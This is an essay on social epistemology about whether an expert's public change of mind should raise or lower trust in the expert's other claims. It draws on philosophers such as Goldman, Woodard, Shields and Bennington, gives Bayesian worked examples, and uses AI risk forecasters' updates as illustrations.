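# Whether a Respected Expert's Change of View Should Raise or Lower Trust in the Expert's Other Claims

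## The question, and how a layperson can judge an expert

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make chatbots such as ChatGPT possible, said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether such systems would become more intelligent than people. Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned from Google to share his concerns about the danger. He told the New York Times, in an interview quoted by the German broadcaster DW, that he had once thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

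Suppose someone trusted Hinton before that month, or trusted another expert who then publicly gave up a considered view. Should that person now trust the expert's other claims more, less, or about as much as before?

The question belongs to social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things through one another. Philosophers in that field have written at length about what to do when two equally able people disagree, but much less about changes of mind, as Woodard (2025) points out in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*. She asks whether a person should reconsider a belief on learning that someone else has given it up. Whether to trust that person on other matters is a separate question and may have a different answer.

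### Three objects of trust

A listener may trust or distrust three kinds of claim from the expert. The first is the new view itself, which in Hinton's case is that machines more intelligent than people may be near. The second is the expert's other claims in the same field, such as what a neural network of a given design can learn. The third is claims outside the field. For example, Hinton also said in 2023 that he feared the technology would make jobs obsolete, which is a matter for labour economists at least as much as for computer scientists.

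One change of mind can affect trust in an expert's other claims by different amounts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a domain, more than the vast majority of people have, and the skill to apply them to new questions there. On that definition, a misjudgement about neural networks is a reason to re-examine the expert's other claims about neural networks. It has little bearing on the expert's claims about wages, which that expertise never did much to support. But character traits carry over between domains more than knowledge does, so if a public retraction is a sign of honesty, that honesty may well extend to what the expert says about wages.

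### What counts as a change of mind

People gain and lose beliefs in many ways, and only some of these are changes of mind. In *Mind and change of mind*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1979) held that a creature that can change its mind must be able to conform to standards, judge when they apply, and respond to criticism. In a passage that Woodard quotes, Baier describes a change of mind as "second thoughts which are revised judgments, revised to correct faults of judgment". Woodard remarks that a bump on the head may alter someone's beliefs without the person reconsidering anything. Forgetting is not a change of mind for the same reason. Daniel Dennett, who follows Baier here, calls forgetting merely "a way of divesting oneself of an opinion".

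The expert must also have made a judgement that could be revised. Dennett uses "opinion" for a reflective commitment to the truth of a sentence and, according to a guest post on a philosophy blog, *If you want my opinion* (2007), he thinks that social pressure often prompts people to form one. When asked for a view, they stop deliberating and commit themselves, which is how he defines making up one's mind. Experts face that pressure whenever a journalist calls, so a view that an expert later drops may have had little thought behind it. Woodard gives a case from the writer Ian Leslie, who believed that he had changed his mind about a decision but realised on reflection that he had never really opposed it. He had disliked a story about the decision and the people telling it.

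A change in what someone says publicly may not reflect a change in what they believe. Woodard gives examples from the 2025 United States confirmation hearings, where Tulsi Gabbard endorsed a surveillance programme she had long distrusted and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, professed support for the polio vaccine. Both needed senators' votes. Whole groups can also seem to change their minds when it becomes safe for people to voice a view they already held privately. Conversely, an expert who has never publicly reversed a view may have done so privately. One contributor to Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), a collection of answers from scientists and scholars, observes that some of his colleagues are open about changing their minds and others are secretive.

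### Belief in degrees

People rarely go from belief to disbelief in one step. A contributor to Edge treats belief as a matter of degree, or credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Before learning a friend's birthday, the writer's credence that it falls on 11 August is about 1 in 365, and after the friend names that date, it is nearly 100%. The writer also counts it as a change of mind when the date is later forgotten and the credence spreads over the summer months. Baier's and Dennett's narrower usage is more useful for judging experts, because forgetting something is not evidence about a person's judgement.

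How far a piece of evidence should move a credence depends on the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose that a walker puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 20% and then hears a forecast of rain. In the past this forecaster has announced rain before 80% of wet days and before 10% of dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. The rule for updating is

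odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

The walker's odds on rain were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is a credence of about 67%. Counting days gives the same result. Out of 100 such days, 20 are wet and 80 are dry. The forecaster announces rain before 16 of the wet days and 8 of the dry ones, so 16 of the 24 announcements are correct. A forecaster who announced rain before the same proportion of wet days as dry days would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and those announcements should not change anyone's credence, however confident the forecaster sounded.

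Forecasters can also attach probabilities to their announcements. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. (Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, uses the word differently, for a scientist's appraisal of a colleague based on the scientist's own opinions.) Even a calibrated expert will be wrong about roughly three in ten of the claims made at 70% confidence, so we should expect some of these to be withdrawn. Withdrawing a claim made at 99% is more embarrassing.

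The walker who was 80% sure of a dry day had done nothing foolish. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, uses an updated weather forecast to illustrate that new evidence can require people to lower their confidence without indicating that they were less than perfectly rational before. Evidence about their own thinking is different. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes higher-order evidence as evidence that bears directly on how reliable someone's thinking about a topic is. It gives the example of a person who draws a confident conclusion from statistics and then receives evidence of being bad at statistical thinking. Most of the literature deals with higher-order evidence that undermines confidence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that such evidence can also support it.

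An expert's change of mind can be evidence about the subject or about the expert. If a new experiment prompted the change, the listener learns mostly about the experiment, but if the expert had misread results that had been available for years, the listener learns something about the expert. Most of the disagreement over whether to trust the expert's other claims more or less starts from this second case.

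### Goldman's novice and five sources of evidence

A novice is someone who must judge an expert's claim without being able to assess the evidence for it directly. Goldman asks how a novice can be justified in trusting one of two experts who contradict each other. John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley held that hearers may accept what a speaker asserts unless they have a reason not to. Goldman answers that this default doesn't help in a dispute, because nobody can be entitled, all things considered, to believe two incompatible claims. An expert who asserts something one year and denies it the next leaves the novice in much the same position. The novice needs evidence about the speakers, and Goldman examines five sources of it.

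Novices have trouble judging experts' arguments directly because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that they belong to the field and a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice can watch the experts debate. If one expert has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence the opponent offers, and the opponent never manages a rebuttal in return, the novice has some indirect reason to think that the first expert knows more. Goldman warns that quickness and smoothness are far weaker signs, since well-coached witnesses have them too.

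Counting the other experts on each side looks safer. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show that an extra voice may nonetheless add nothing. Take a guru and a disciple who believes whatever the guru believes. The disciple will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the agreement is no more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A disciple who copies only 80% of the guru's opinions, or 40%, is no better, provided that the copying is as likely when the guru has made a mistake as when he has not. Let X and Y be two experts and H the claim. Y's agreement with X strengthens the case for H only if

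If X believes H, Y is more likely to believe H when H is true than when H is false.

Y can meet this condition by running a separate experiment or by checking X's reasons for flaws that X overlooked. Goldman's test case is creationism. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he thinks their numbers alone would not justify a novice in siding with them, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

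Credentials are a form of agreement too. Academic institutions and professional bodies certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the findings that the certifiers regard as fundamental. If the certifiers are wrong about the fundamentals, credentials do not help a layperson judge expertise. Goldman gives the example of the mental health profession, which Robyn Dawes criticized as having many credentials but doubtful expertise.

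Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising, but the gap is wide enough to justify some caution. Guerrero writes in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that situations calling for such caution are very common, because patients, clients and voters all depend on people who know more than they do and whose interests only partly match theirs. Expertise makes testimony more valuable but also harder for the listener to check. A bias that a whole discipline shares is even harder to detect, because the colleagues a novice might consult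 share it too.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes check claims they couldn't judge when the claims were made, because a claim can be esoteric at one time and open to everybody at another. Few people in the year 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there will know on the day. A novice who sees someone get such things right repeatedly can infer that this person has special knowledge, without acquiring any of it. Luck becomes an implausible explanation when there are thousands of possible answers, as with the choice of a drug for an ailment.

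A recent simulation suggests that this requires little reasoning. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) took the probabilities that 376 people had assigned to 1,200 general knowledge claims, half of them true, and built one artificial agent from each person's answers. In every round, each agent picks a claim, draws another agent's name from an urn and compares their two answers by Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). The agent then adds another ticket to its urn with the name of whichever did better. Over many rounds, the agents deferred more and more to the most accurate among them, and this happened faster when they pooled their tickets into a common reputation. But the simulation provides the right answer after every consultation. Someone listening to forecasts about the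 next 30 years cannot check them this way, and Goldman concedes that novices will only occasionally know the track records of the experts in a dispute.

### How a change of mind bears on these sources

A retraction seems to worsen an expert's track record, since the expert now says that an earlier claim was false. Anyone in Santa Fe can see whether an eclipse predicted there occurs, but when an expert recants, the only evidence that the earlier claim was wrong may be the expert's newer opinion, which a novice can check no better than the old one. If the newer opinion is the mistaken one, the expert has abandoned a true claim, and the record is worse in a way that nobody outside the field can yet see.

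Evidence about interests may support the opposite conclusion. It is hard to suspect an expert of self-interest for giving up a view that their salary or friendships depended on, unless the new view is more fashionable or pays better.

When a layperson judges an expert by their arguments, a change of view has a mixed effect. An expert who has defended both positions ought to know the best case for each, and can explain to an outsider why they changed their mind. But the earlier arguments presumably impressed the layperson too, and the expert now thinks they fail. Anyone who trusted the expert for their command of the debate has just learned that the expert also had that command when they were wrong.

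When an expert gives up one position for a rival one, the number of experts on each side changes by one. This gives a layperson evidence only if the expert weighed the reasons instead of following colleagues. The change hardly affects the expert's credentials, unless the expert has rejected something that the certifying institution treats as fundamental.

The evidence points both ways, and people have drawn three conclusions about the expert's other claims. The first is that trust should go up. Woodard's case for taking converts seriously lends itself to this view, because it rests on the link between reconsidering a judgement and improving it. The second is that trust should go down. Woodard states the worry herself: converts "have admitted to being wrong before; why trust their judgment now?" A 2020 post on the Oxford University Press blog takes up a related suspicion, that philosophers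 who often change their minds adopt positions too quickly, and replies that endless wavering can also come from taking belief formation very seriously. The third is that trust should stay nearly the same, because the retracted claim may be one of hundreds and the expert may have reasoned well both before and after new evidence arrived.

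## The case for raising trust

In the eighteenth century, the Anglican clergymen George Berkeley and Joseph Butler defended Christianity by pointing to people who had come to believe in it against their own inclinations or interests. In Berkeley's dialogue *Alciphron* (1732), a free-thinker asks for testimony in Christianity's favour from Jews and heathens. His opponent answers that early believers had been Jews or heathens themselves, and asks whether their testimony is not "so much the stronger" if the truth converted them "in spite of their prejudices" (quoted in Woodard). Butler thought Christ's miracles were more credible because the people who claimed to have witnessed them became Christians even though it made their lives harder.

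Both arguments rule out other explanations for a belief. A person with a Christian upbringing would probably profess Christianity whether or not it was true, so the profession is little evidence of its truth. Upbringing can't explain why a former opponent believes, and self-interest can't explain why anyone accepts hardship for a belief. John Henry Newman described the social hardship in 1841, four years before he left the Church of England for Rome. *Musings on the gift and grace of conversion*, in Catholic World Report, opens with his remark that a convert is "undeniably in favour with no party", and that even impartial people first suspect fickleness or private interest.

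Berkeley and Butler, however, were arguing for Christianity, not for the general good judgement of converts. Their arguments alone would not have shown whether to trust an early Christian physician about fevers. Modern philosophers who defend converts have also written mostly about the view the converts adopted.

### Woodard's paired cases

Woodard distinguishes static disagreement, in which neither party has ever thought otherwise, from dynamic disagreement, in which one party used to hold the other's view. In her example, Alex thinks that pragmatism, the tradition that ties the meaning and worth of ideas to their practical consequences, is a fruitful approach to philosophy, while Brisa thinks it is superficial and unsystematic. Their disagreement is static if both have always held these views, and dynamic if Alex used to share Brisa's opinion.

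Woodard thinks that, other things being equal, Brisa should feel more pressure to reconsider in the dynamic version. Alex's present opinion is the same in both versions, so the extra pressure must come from his history. Woodard finds the same pattern in a dispute about values. Alicia tells Bella that family matters more than friendship, and Bella takes this more seriously if Alicia adds that she used to put friends first. Woodard says many people share these intuitions, but readers who don't share them need an explanation of why history should matter.

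Her explanation starts from the idea that people who reconsider a judgement usually bring to it everything they considered the first time and something more. Philosophers who write about disagreement compare people by their evidence, background knowledge, cognitive ability, time and attention, and intellectual virtues and biases. According to Woodard, a genuine change of mind is a sign that someone may have

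- improved, by taking in more evidence, correcting errors or refining their reasoning;
- given the question more time and sustained attention;
- shown intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness and humility;
- avoided biases such as dogmatism, or believing something only because they grew up with it.

Any of these signs can mislead. Brisa may still have better evidence than Alex, or Alex may have changed his mind carelessly. Woodard also does not connect changing one's mind with background knowledge. A layperson relies on an expert largely because of that knowledge, and a change of mind is no evidence that the expert has more of it than before.

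Alex has a further advantage because he once held Brisa's view, for reasons like hers, and gave it up. Perhaps she would also become a pragmatist if she thought about it for longer. She could more comfortably keep her own view if he had always been a pragmatist. She could then suppose that he had never felt the force of her objections, or that they simply weigh the evidence differently. The second response appeals to permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes justify more than one conclusion.

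Woodard says Brisa gains three things from learning about Alex's history. She gets higher-order evidence, because Alex may have corrected a mistake that she is still making. She also has a reason to reopen the question. And she has evidence that more evidence exists, since something presumably changed Alex's mind, and she may have missed it or given it too little weight.

None of this is yet a reason to believe that pragmatism is fruitful. Woodard contrasts this case with ordinary expert testimony, where the word of a recognized superior can justify a change of belief by itself. Alex is only a possible superior, so Brisa should look into the matter before deferring to him. If he explains his reasons and she finds them good, those reasons can support pragmatism directly. A philosopher in Brisa's position can judge his reasons, but a novice who hears that an oncologist has changed her mind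 about a drug has the same reason to look again and may not be able to judge what they find.

### Testing a change

Woodard does not think every reported change deserves this response. She first asks whether the change was genuine. Politicians sometimes misreport their views on purpose, but honest people also misremember theirs. She quotes the novelist Julian Barnes, who writes that we retell our lives "usually – to our own advantage" and that we always believe a change of mind to be an improvement. An expert who sincerely recalls having been a firm sceptic may therefore exaggerate how firm the scepticism was.

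Woodard then considers the motive. People supposedly become more conservative as they age, and Barnes lists possible explanations among his friends: some have more money to protect, some are tired of change, and some have come to regard the principles of their youth as foolish. Woodard thinks only the last could plausibly count as reconsidering the reasons. She is less sure about experiences such as parenthood and bereavement, which may draw someone's attention to a good reason they had overlooked, even though the experiences aren't arguments themselves.

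Since outsiders can't observe motives, Woodard recommends looking at what a person gains or loses by changing their view. A change that brings promotion or approval is weaker evidence than one made at a personal loss, and mass conversion under threat of death is very weak evidence. She adds that a convert's staying with the new view is less informative if returning to the old one would mean losing a job or a community.

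Two researchers who change their minds and reach the same conclusion from different backgrounds and by different methods provide more evidence than two who share a social circle, for the reason Goldman gave about gurus and disciples. Woodard also applies this test of independence to asymmetric migration, in which many more people move from one position to a rival than move back.

The last two items on Woodard's list are expertise and track record. A philosopher who revises a view after decades of work deserves more attention than first-year students who abandon an unreflective belief in moral facts for relativism and will probably change their minds again with more training. A history of exchanging true beliefs for false ones, or of shifting erratically without visible improvement, counts against a new change. But Woodard acknowledges that changes of mind appeal as evidence partly because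 listeners often can't check the beliefs themselves, so a novice will often be unable to judge an expert's track record.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam does well on most of these tests. He criticized pragmatism early in his career and later became one of its most enthusiastic advocates. Woodard observes that he had nothing to gain by inventing the change, that he explained his reasons in detail, and that he already had a reputation for care. She argues that conformity is also an unlikely explanation if pragmatism was out of favour when he adopted it. Philip Kitcher, who had once called pragmatists "well-intentioned but benighted", later ranked pragmatism with Kant's work in philosophical significance. His change adds to the evidence from Putnam's only to the extent that Putnam's didn't cause it.

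The test of track record is harder to apply to Hilary Putnam, because he changed his mind so often. A satirical dictionary of philosophy defines a "hilary", named after him, as a unit of intellectual time, as in "that's what I thought three or four hilaries ago". One reversal might lead a reader to take Putnam's new view more seriously, but after several, the reader might also expect him to give it up eventually. The changes may show how willing he was to follow an argument, but they are also a reason not to treat his latest conclusion as settled.

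### Shields on changing one's mind at a cost

Shields, in *On the value of changing your mind*, draws a stronger conclusion about the person. He begins with a problem for anyone who relies on experts, which is how to tell a real commitment to truth, knowledge and understanding from a performance of it. A public relations specialist defending a corporation and a researcher whose job depends on results the corporation likes both offer arguments and evidence. Both seem to care about the truth, and the researcher may sincerely believe that he does. People also fool themselves in this way when they collect evidence for whatever suits their politics.

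Shields borrows the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's account of commitment as an intention to engage with something and a readiness to keep that intention when it becomes inconvenient. A student who gives up biology after the first grade below an A was committed to being an A student, not to biology. Similarly, Shields thinks we can't tell whether someone is committed to the truth until the truth becomes inconvenient for them.

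By changing views, the expert may lose money, a job, friends, a community, or simply pride. The loss must be substantial after any compensation, so brief embarrassment doesn't count if the change also makes the expert rich. Shields compares his reasoning to Kant's discussion of a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price. Honesty is good for business, so the fair price doesn't show whether the shopkeeper cares about honesty. We could be more confident that he does if honesty were bad for business.

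People who defend an unpopular truth can also suffer for it, but Shields regards this as weaker evidence. The lone defender may enjoy being right, as well as the role of martyr or free thinker. Someone who publicly gives up a view does not even have the satisfaction of having been right. His example of a scientist with no apparent selfish motive is the evolutionary biologist Daniel Bolnick, who discovered that a striking result he had published came from faulty code. Bolnick contacted the publisher to retract the paper and said he was "horrified" and "mortified".

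Shields then argues that the ideal thinker must have made at least one mistake. He imagines a Self-Serving Know-It-All, whose beliefs are all true and who always weighs the evidence correctly, but only because being right is gratifying or useful. If error became more gratifying, this person would choose error. Shields says it is better to value truth for its own sake, and that the best evidence that people do so is their willingness to admit a mistake even when doing so hurts them. A person who has never been wrong has had no opportunity to do this. He therefore rejects the usual view that an ideal thinker responds to all evidence without error.

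One of the paper's reviewers objected that this confuses having a virtue with making it visible. A brave person who is bad at hiding fear shows more of it than other brave people, but that doesn't make the person braver. Shields replies that overcoming an obstacle is often part of having a virtue to a high degree, and that on Calhoun's account a commitment exists only through what a person does to sustain it. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks a commitment can exist before it is tested. Listeners don't need to settle that dispute, because they have to rely on the evidence they can see. A costly retraction is good evidence that an expert cares about the truth, and an expert who has never retracted anything hasn't provided that particular evidence.

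Putnam is one of Shields's main examples too. After Putnam's death, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum praised the "total vulnerability" of his way of philosophizing, and Putnam had admired Rudolf Carnap for putting the search for truth above personal vanity. But this praise creates a difficulty, because philosophers may benefit from changing their minds if their colleagues honour them for it. Shields answers that Putnam's critics treated his changes as a character defect, and that people praise changing one's mind far more than they do it. Whether experts lose standing when they change their views is an empirical question.

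Nussbaum also wrote that Putnam delighted in being led to change his mind. That would weaken him as an example, since what looks like a sacrifice can be done for pleasure. Shields reads her as saying that Putnam was glad to find himself open to argument, not that he changed his mind in order to feel glad. But Shields concedes that Putnam would be an even better example if the changes had distressed him, and in that respect he prefers Bolnick as an example.

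This argument for more trust would become weaker if everyone accepted it. Shields says that experts who change their minds risk being doubted on other questions. If people trusted them more instead, they would risk less, and changing their minds would be weaker evidence of commitment. Woodard notices the same tension when she considers whether to reduce the risks of changing one's mind. Shields replies that even in a world that rewarded every good intellectual practice, converts would still miss the satisfaction of having been right from the start, but that is a much smaller loss than the loss of a career.

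### Cults and reluctant converts

People also make great sacrifices for bad ideas. A new member of a cult may give up savings, friends and family, and Woodard accepts that this can be a genuine change of belief without being an intellectual improvement. She replies that the new member may gain something in return, such as belonging or a sense of purpose, and may think the sacrifice worthwhile. She concludes that sacrifice alone is an unreliable sign, and that we have to consider both losses and gains as the person experiences them.

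Her reply makes the test more accurate but harder to apply. Outsiders can see that a scientist resigned from a well-paid job, but they can't easily see how much the scientist enjoys the attention that followed. And some people who join cults may simply have found bad arguments convincing. Their sacrifice shows that they are sincere, but they can still be wrong. Shields can exclude them because he limits his claim to changes made in response to good evidence. But a novice who could tell that the evidence was good would not need to rely on the expert's sacrifice.

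This objection is weaker against what the philosopher Joshua DiPaolo calls a reluctant convert, someone who did not want to accept the new view and looked hard for reasons to reject it. His examples include C. S. Lewis, who resisted belief in God partly because it seemed a burden, and Michelle Alexander, who at first thought it crazy to compare mass incarceration in the United States to the Jim Crow laws and then wrote a well-known book making the comparison. Such converts were reluctant before they changed their minds, but they may have no doubts about the view now.

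Reluctance counts against wishful thinking more directly than sacrifice does. People can give up a lot for something they badly want, as many recruits to cults presumably do, but desire does not so easily explain why someone adopted a view they hoped was false. DiPaolo also thinks that resistance can improve an inquiry, because someone looking for a way out may consider more alternatives and be less gullible. But he is mainly interested in who makes the best advocate for an idea. He finds that people who never converted have advantages of their own and that psychologists would have to measure how much conversion matters. A listener must also rely on the convert's own account of having resisted, which is subject to Barnes's warning about flattering memories.

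### Bennington's conditions for an expert

In *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, Bennington (2020) considers a novice who trusts an expert and then learns that the expert has changed sides. Bennington argues that the conversion sometimes gives the novice more than the expert's word for a different view. If an expert used to deny a claim, now asserts it, and does not seem to have had a biased motive, the novice has reason to think that the evidence must have been very strong.

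The conversion counts, on this account, if it was a response to evidence, and four conditions indicate that it was:

1. The expert still uses the evidential standards, formal methods and basic concepts of the other experts in the debate.
2. The expert seems to have converted because of evidence.
3. No bias seems to explain the conversion better.
4. The expert makes successful new predictions from the new view.

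Bennington's model case is Georg Rheticus, a sixteenth-century mathematician whose teacher, Johannes Schöner, accepted Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun and planets circle the earth. In 1539 Rheticus travelled to Poland to find out whether Copernicus's sun-centred system was plausible, and within four months he was convinced. He then wrote Schöner a painstaking explanation. The new system could explain why the outer planets sometimes appear to move backwards, because the earth overtakes them on its inner orbit. It was also consistent, whereas Ptolemy had used one construction for the moon's position and an incompatible one for its apparent size. Bennington thinks the evidence must have been strong for Rheticus to go against his teacher and most of his colleagues.

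The American scientist C. C. Little, whose story Bennington takes from the historian Robert Proctor, fails the test. In a 1944 booklet for the American Cancer Society, Little called it unwise to fill the lungs repeatedly with fine particles of tobacco smoke. He later became the first scientific director of a research committee that the tobacco industry had set up. Asked in 1960 whether he still thought it unwise, he said, "No, as a general answer." His employment explains the change better than any new evidence does. Little also fails the condition about shared concepts. He argued in court that living smokers without cancer proved there was no relationship, but that follows only if a cause must always produce its effect, and other scientists did not use "cause" that way.

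These two cases are easier to sort now than they would have been at the time. Bennington considers the objection that Rheticus looks impressive because we know that the earth moves, and replies that Rheticus's contemporaries already respected his competence and his work. That is reasonable, but it relies on the ordinary credentials Rheticus had before he converted. The condition about predictions would help more, except that a layperson in 1540 couldn't have checked them, and Ptolemy's model also predicted the planets' positions very accurately. The question of trust comes up in the months after a conversion, when a novice has to judge mostly by appearances.

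Bennington treats deference as a matter of degree. How far a novice should defer depends on how good the expert is, how many other experts disagree, how well informed the novice is, and whether other experts are moving in the same direction. An expert's move from the majority position to a minority one should usually count for less, because the majority's testimony is then against it, though Bennington intends Rheticus as a rare exception.

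A novice can give an expert's conversion too little weight or too much. If Rheticus's conversion was good evidence, a believer in the earth-centred system whose confidence didn't fall at all would have been ignoring evidence, and one who ignored Rheticus's critics would have been overconfident. Trusting an expert whose conversion had nothing to do with evidence is gullible. But a smoker who learned about Little and then dismissed all medical experts would be making the mistake Bennington calls cynicism, since one man's bad motive is not evidence against everyone else in medicine.

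To avoid these mistakes, Bennington draws on the philosophers Melissa Lane and Linda Zagzebski. Lane thinks that novices should engage with experts' arguments as well as check their credentials, and that experts should help them do so. Zagzebski argues that an honest person takes care to find out the truth and to communicate it so that others can understand why it is true, rather than just reporting what they happen to believe. An expert who has changed sides can therefore earn trust by showing a lay audience how the evidence led there, which gives the novice some way to judge both the new view and how careful the expert is.

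### Carrying the credit to other claims

If an expert passes all these tests, Woodard and Bennington have given a novice reasons to take the new view more seriously. To trust the expert more on other matters, the novice must also accept that the change reveals a lasting trait and that this trait makes the expert's other claims more likely to be true.

A change of view most plausibly raises trust by showing that the expert is honest. Someone who admits a mistake even though it harms them will probably not lie when they have nothing to lose by telling the truth. Like other character traits, honesty should carry over to claims in other fields. Evidence of it matters most to listeners who doubted the expert's motives. If they suspected a company scientist of repeating whatever the company wanted, and the scientist then publicly contradicts the company, they have good reason to take the scientist's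 other statements more seriously, including earlier ones that favoured the company.

A change of view does less to raise trust in an expert who is already respected. People who already believed that Putnam was honest could not learn much about his honesty from one more reversal. They also relied on him to be right, which honesty doesn't guarantee. Shields himself says that a person with a real commitment to truth may hold many egregiously false beliefs and have terrible ways of forming them. His Know-It-All has only true beliefs but lacks this commitment. A novice who only wanted correct answers would do better to ask the Know-It-All. The commitment becomes important when the truth conflicts with the expert's interests, which the novice often can't observe.

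The other candidate is a habit of checking one's own work. If Bolnick looks for errors in all his papers and retracts the ones that fail, then a paper he hasn't retracted has passed a check that a less careful scientist's papers never went through. Bennington suggests something similar in a footnote, where he says that an expert who changes their mind may be responsive to new evidence, and so possibly more reliable than one who has always held the same position. This is the most direct argument for raising trust in claims the expert has not revised.

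The case for raising trust in an expert's other claims depends on the expert having checked those claims too. Woodard defended the new view on the grounds that the expert had thought about the question twice. The expert may have thought about other questions only once, and by the same reasoning would have no special authority on them. For example, a scientist might find a coding error because a colleague happened to ask about one graph, and correct that result without checking any others. The case is stronger if the expert says which other conclusions relied on the same reasoning and reports having rechecked them.

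Changing one's mind can even make a person less careful afterwards. In *Conversion, Causes, and Closed-Mindedness*, DiPaolo (2020) discusses the complaint that people believe things only because they were raised to. Some converts' beliefs did not originate that way. But he argues that conversion may make them more prone to what he calls epistemic self-licensing, by analogy with the psychological finding that people who have behaved well sometimes feel free to behave worse. A convert who is proud of having been open-minded once may feel less need to be open-minded again.

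Shields discusses DiPaolo's example of an agnostic who comes to believe in God after a rigorous and open-minded inquiry, becomes famous for it, and then dismisses legitimate criticism. Shields replies that the original change was still good evidence of a commitment to truth, but that this evidence weakens over time if the convert ignores good objections and collects rewards. He therefore prefers people like Putnam and Einstein, who kept revising their views. On his account, experts who earn extra trust by changing their minds have to keep earning it by how they handle later criticism.

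## The case for lowering trust

An expert who confidently denied a claim last year and confidently asserts it today was wrong one of those times. A listener can know this without knowing which view is correct. This is an advantage over ordinary track records, where a retraction reveals an earlier mistake only if the newer opinion is right.

Suppose the expert first gave the claim a probability of 10% and now gives it 90%. If the claim is true, the first answer has a Brier score of 0.81 and the second a score of 0.01, where lower is better. If the claim is false, the scores are reversed. The average is 0.41 in both cases, which is worse than the 0.25 the expert would have averaged by admitting ignorance and saying 50% both times.

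The expert's other claims came from the same judgement as the one they abandoned. Someone who misread the evidence about one property of neural networks probably used the same habits to read the evidence about others, and to decide how confident to sound. If a bathroom scale shows 60 kilograms for one person and 80 for the same person a minute later, the rest of the family will doubt their own readings too. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has similarly argued that the early forecasts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, are a reason to defer to him less.

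An expert's evidence can change a great deal in a year, and experts who change their minds usually say that this is what happened. New evidence can justify a change of view, but the strongest case for lowering trust is that large changes should be rare, because a good first credence already allows for the evidence that might arrive later.

### Predictable changes of mind

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote an essay about a pattern he had noticed in himself and others. People try a new AI model, find it impressive, and become much more worried that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. That makes sense if they didn't expect AI to improve so quickly, but people who did expect it should have been worried already.

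His argument depends on a property of Bayesian reasoners, who update their credences by the odds rule that the walker used for the rain forecast. The average of their possible later credences, weighted by how likely each is, equals their current credence. The walker began with a 20% credence in rain. On 24 days in 100 the forecaster announces rain, and the walker's credence rises to 67%. On the other 76 days it falls to about 5%, because only 4 of those days turn out wet. The higher credence contributes 16 percentage points to the weighted average and the lower one contributes 4, for a total of 20%.

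The walker can still predict the direction of the change, since the credence will fall on 76 days out of 100. Carlsmith says that people often get this wrong. He imagines someone who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. This person should be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise. But the likely rise is one point and the unlikely fall is 99 points, so the two balance when weighted by their probabilities. A rational person cannot expect their credence to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they could change it now.

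People who don't change their view now can lose money by their own standards. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks that GPT-6, which did not exist when Carlsmith wrote, will probably be frighteningly capable. They give catastrophe a 20% chance if it is. On that estimate, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe would be worth $20, so they agree in advance to sell one for $30, but only if GPT-6 is that capable. When the model arrives, they are much more frightened than they expected to be, and their estimate jumps to 50%. They now have to sell for $30 a ticket they value at $50.

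Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. These numbers implied that, if faced with such systems, he would on average be about 92% confident of surviving them. On reflection he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the probability of catastrophe. He compares his mistake to that of young men who enlist knowing that the trenches will be unpleasant and are still shocked by them.

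An expert who changes their view after seeing a new system seems to have responded to new evidence. But if they had predicted a system like it, they already had most of the relevant information and had not used it properly. A listener then has reason to wonder what other conclusions the expert has worked out on paper but not taken seriously.

### How rare a large change should be

Let p be someone's credence in a claim now, and q some higher credence. If the person is calibrated, then

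chance of ever reaching q ≤ p/q.

If a calibrated reasoner gives each of 1,000 claims a 1% chance, about 10 of them are true. If the reasoner's credence later reaches 50% for some of these claims, half of that group must be true for the reasoner to be calibrated. Because only about 10 claims are true, the group can contain at most 20 claims, or 2% of the original 1,000. If the reasoner had started at 10%, about 100 claims would be true, and at most 200, or 20%, could reach 50%. These limits also cover claims that reach 50% and later fall back.

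According to Carlsmith, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. By that standard, his own move from 5% to more than 10% should have had less than a 50% chance of happening. The bound is much tighter for extreme credences. He mentions the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, which was 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone who believed that number should see at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. Likewise, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

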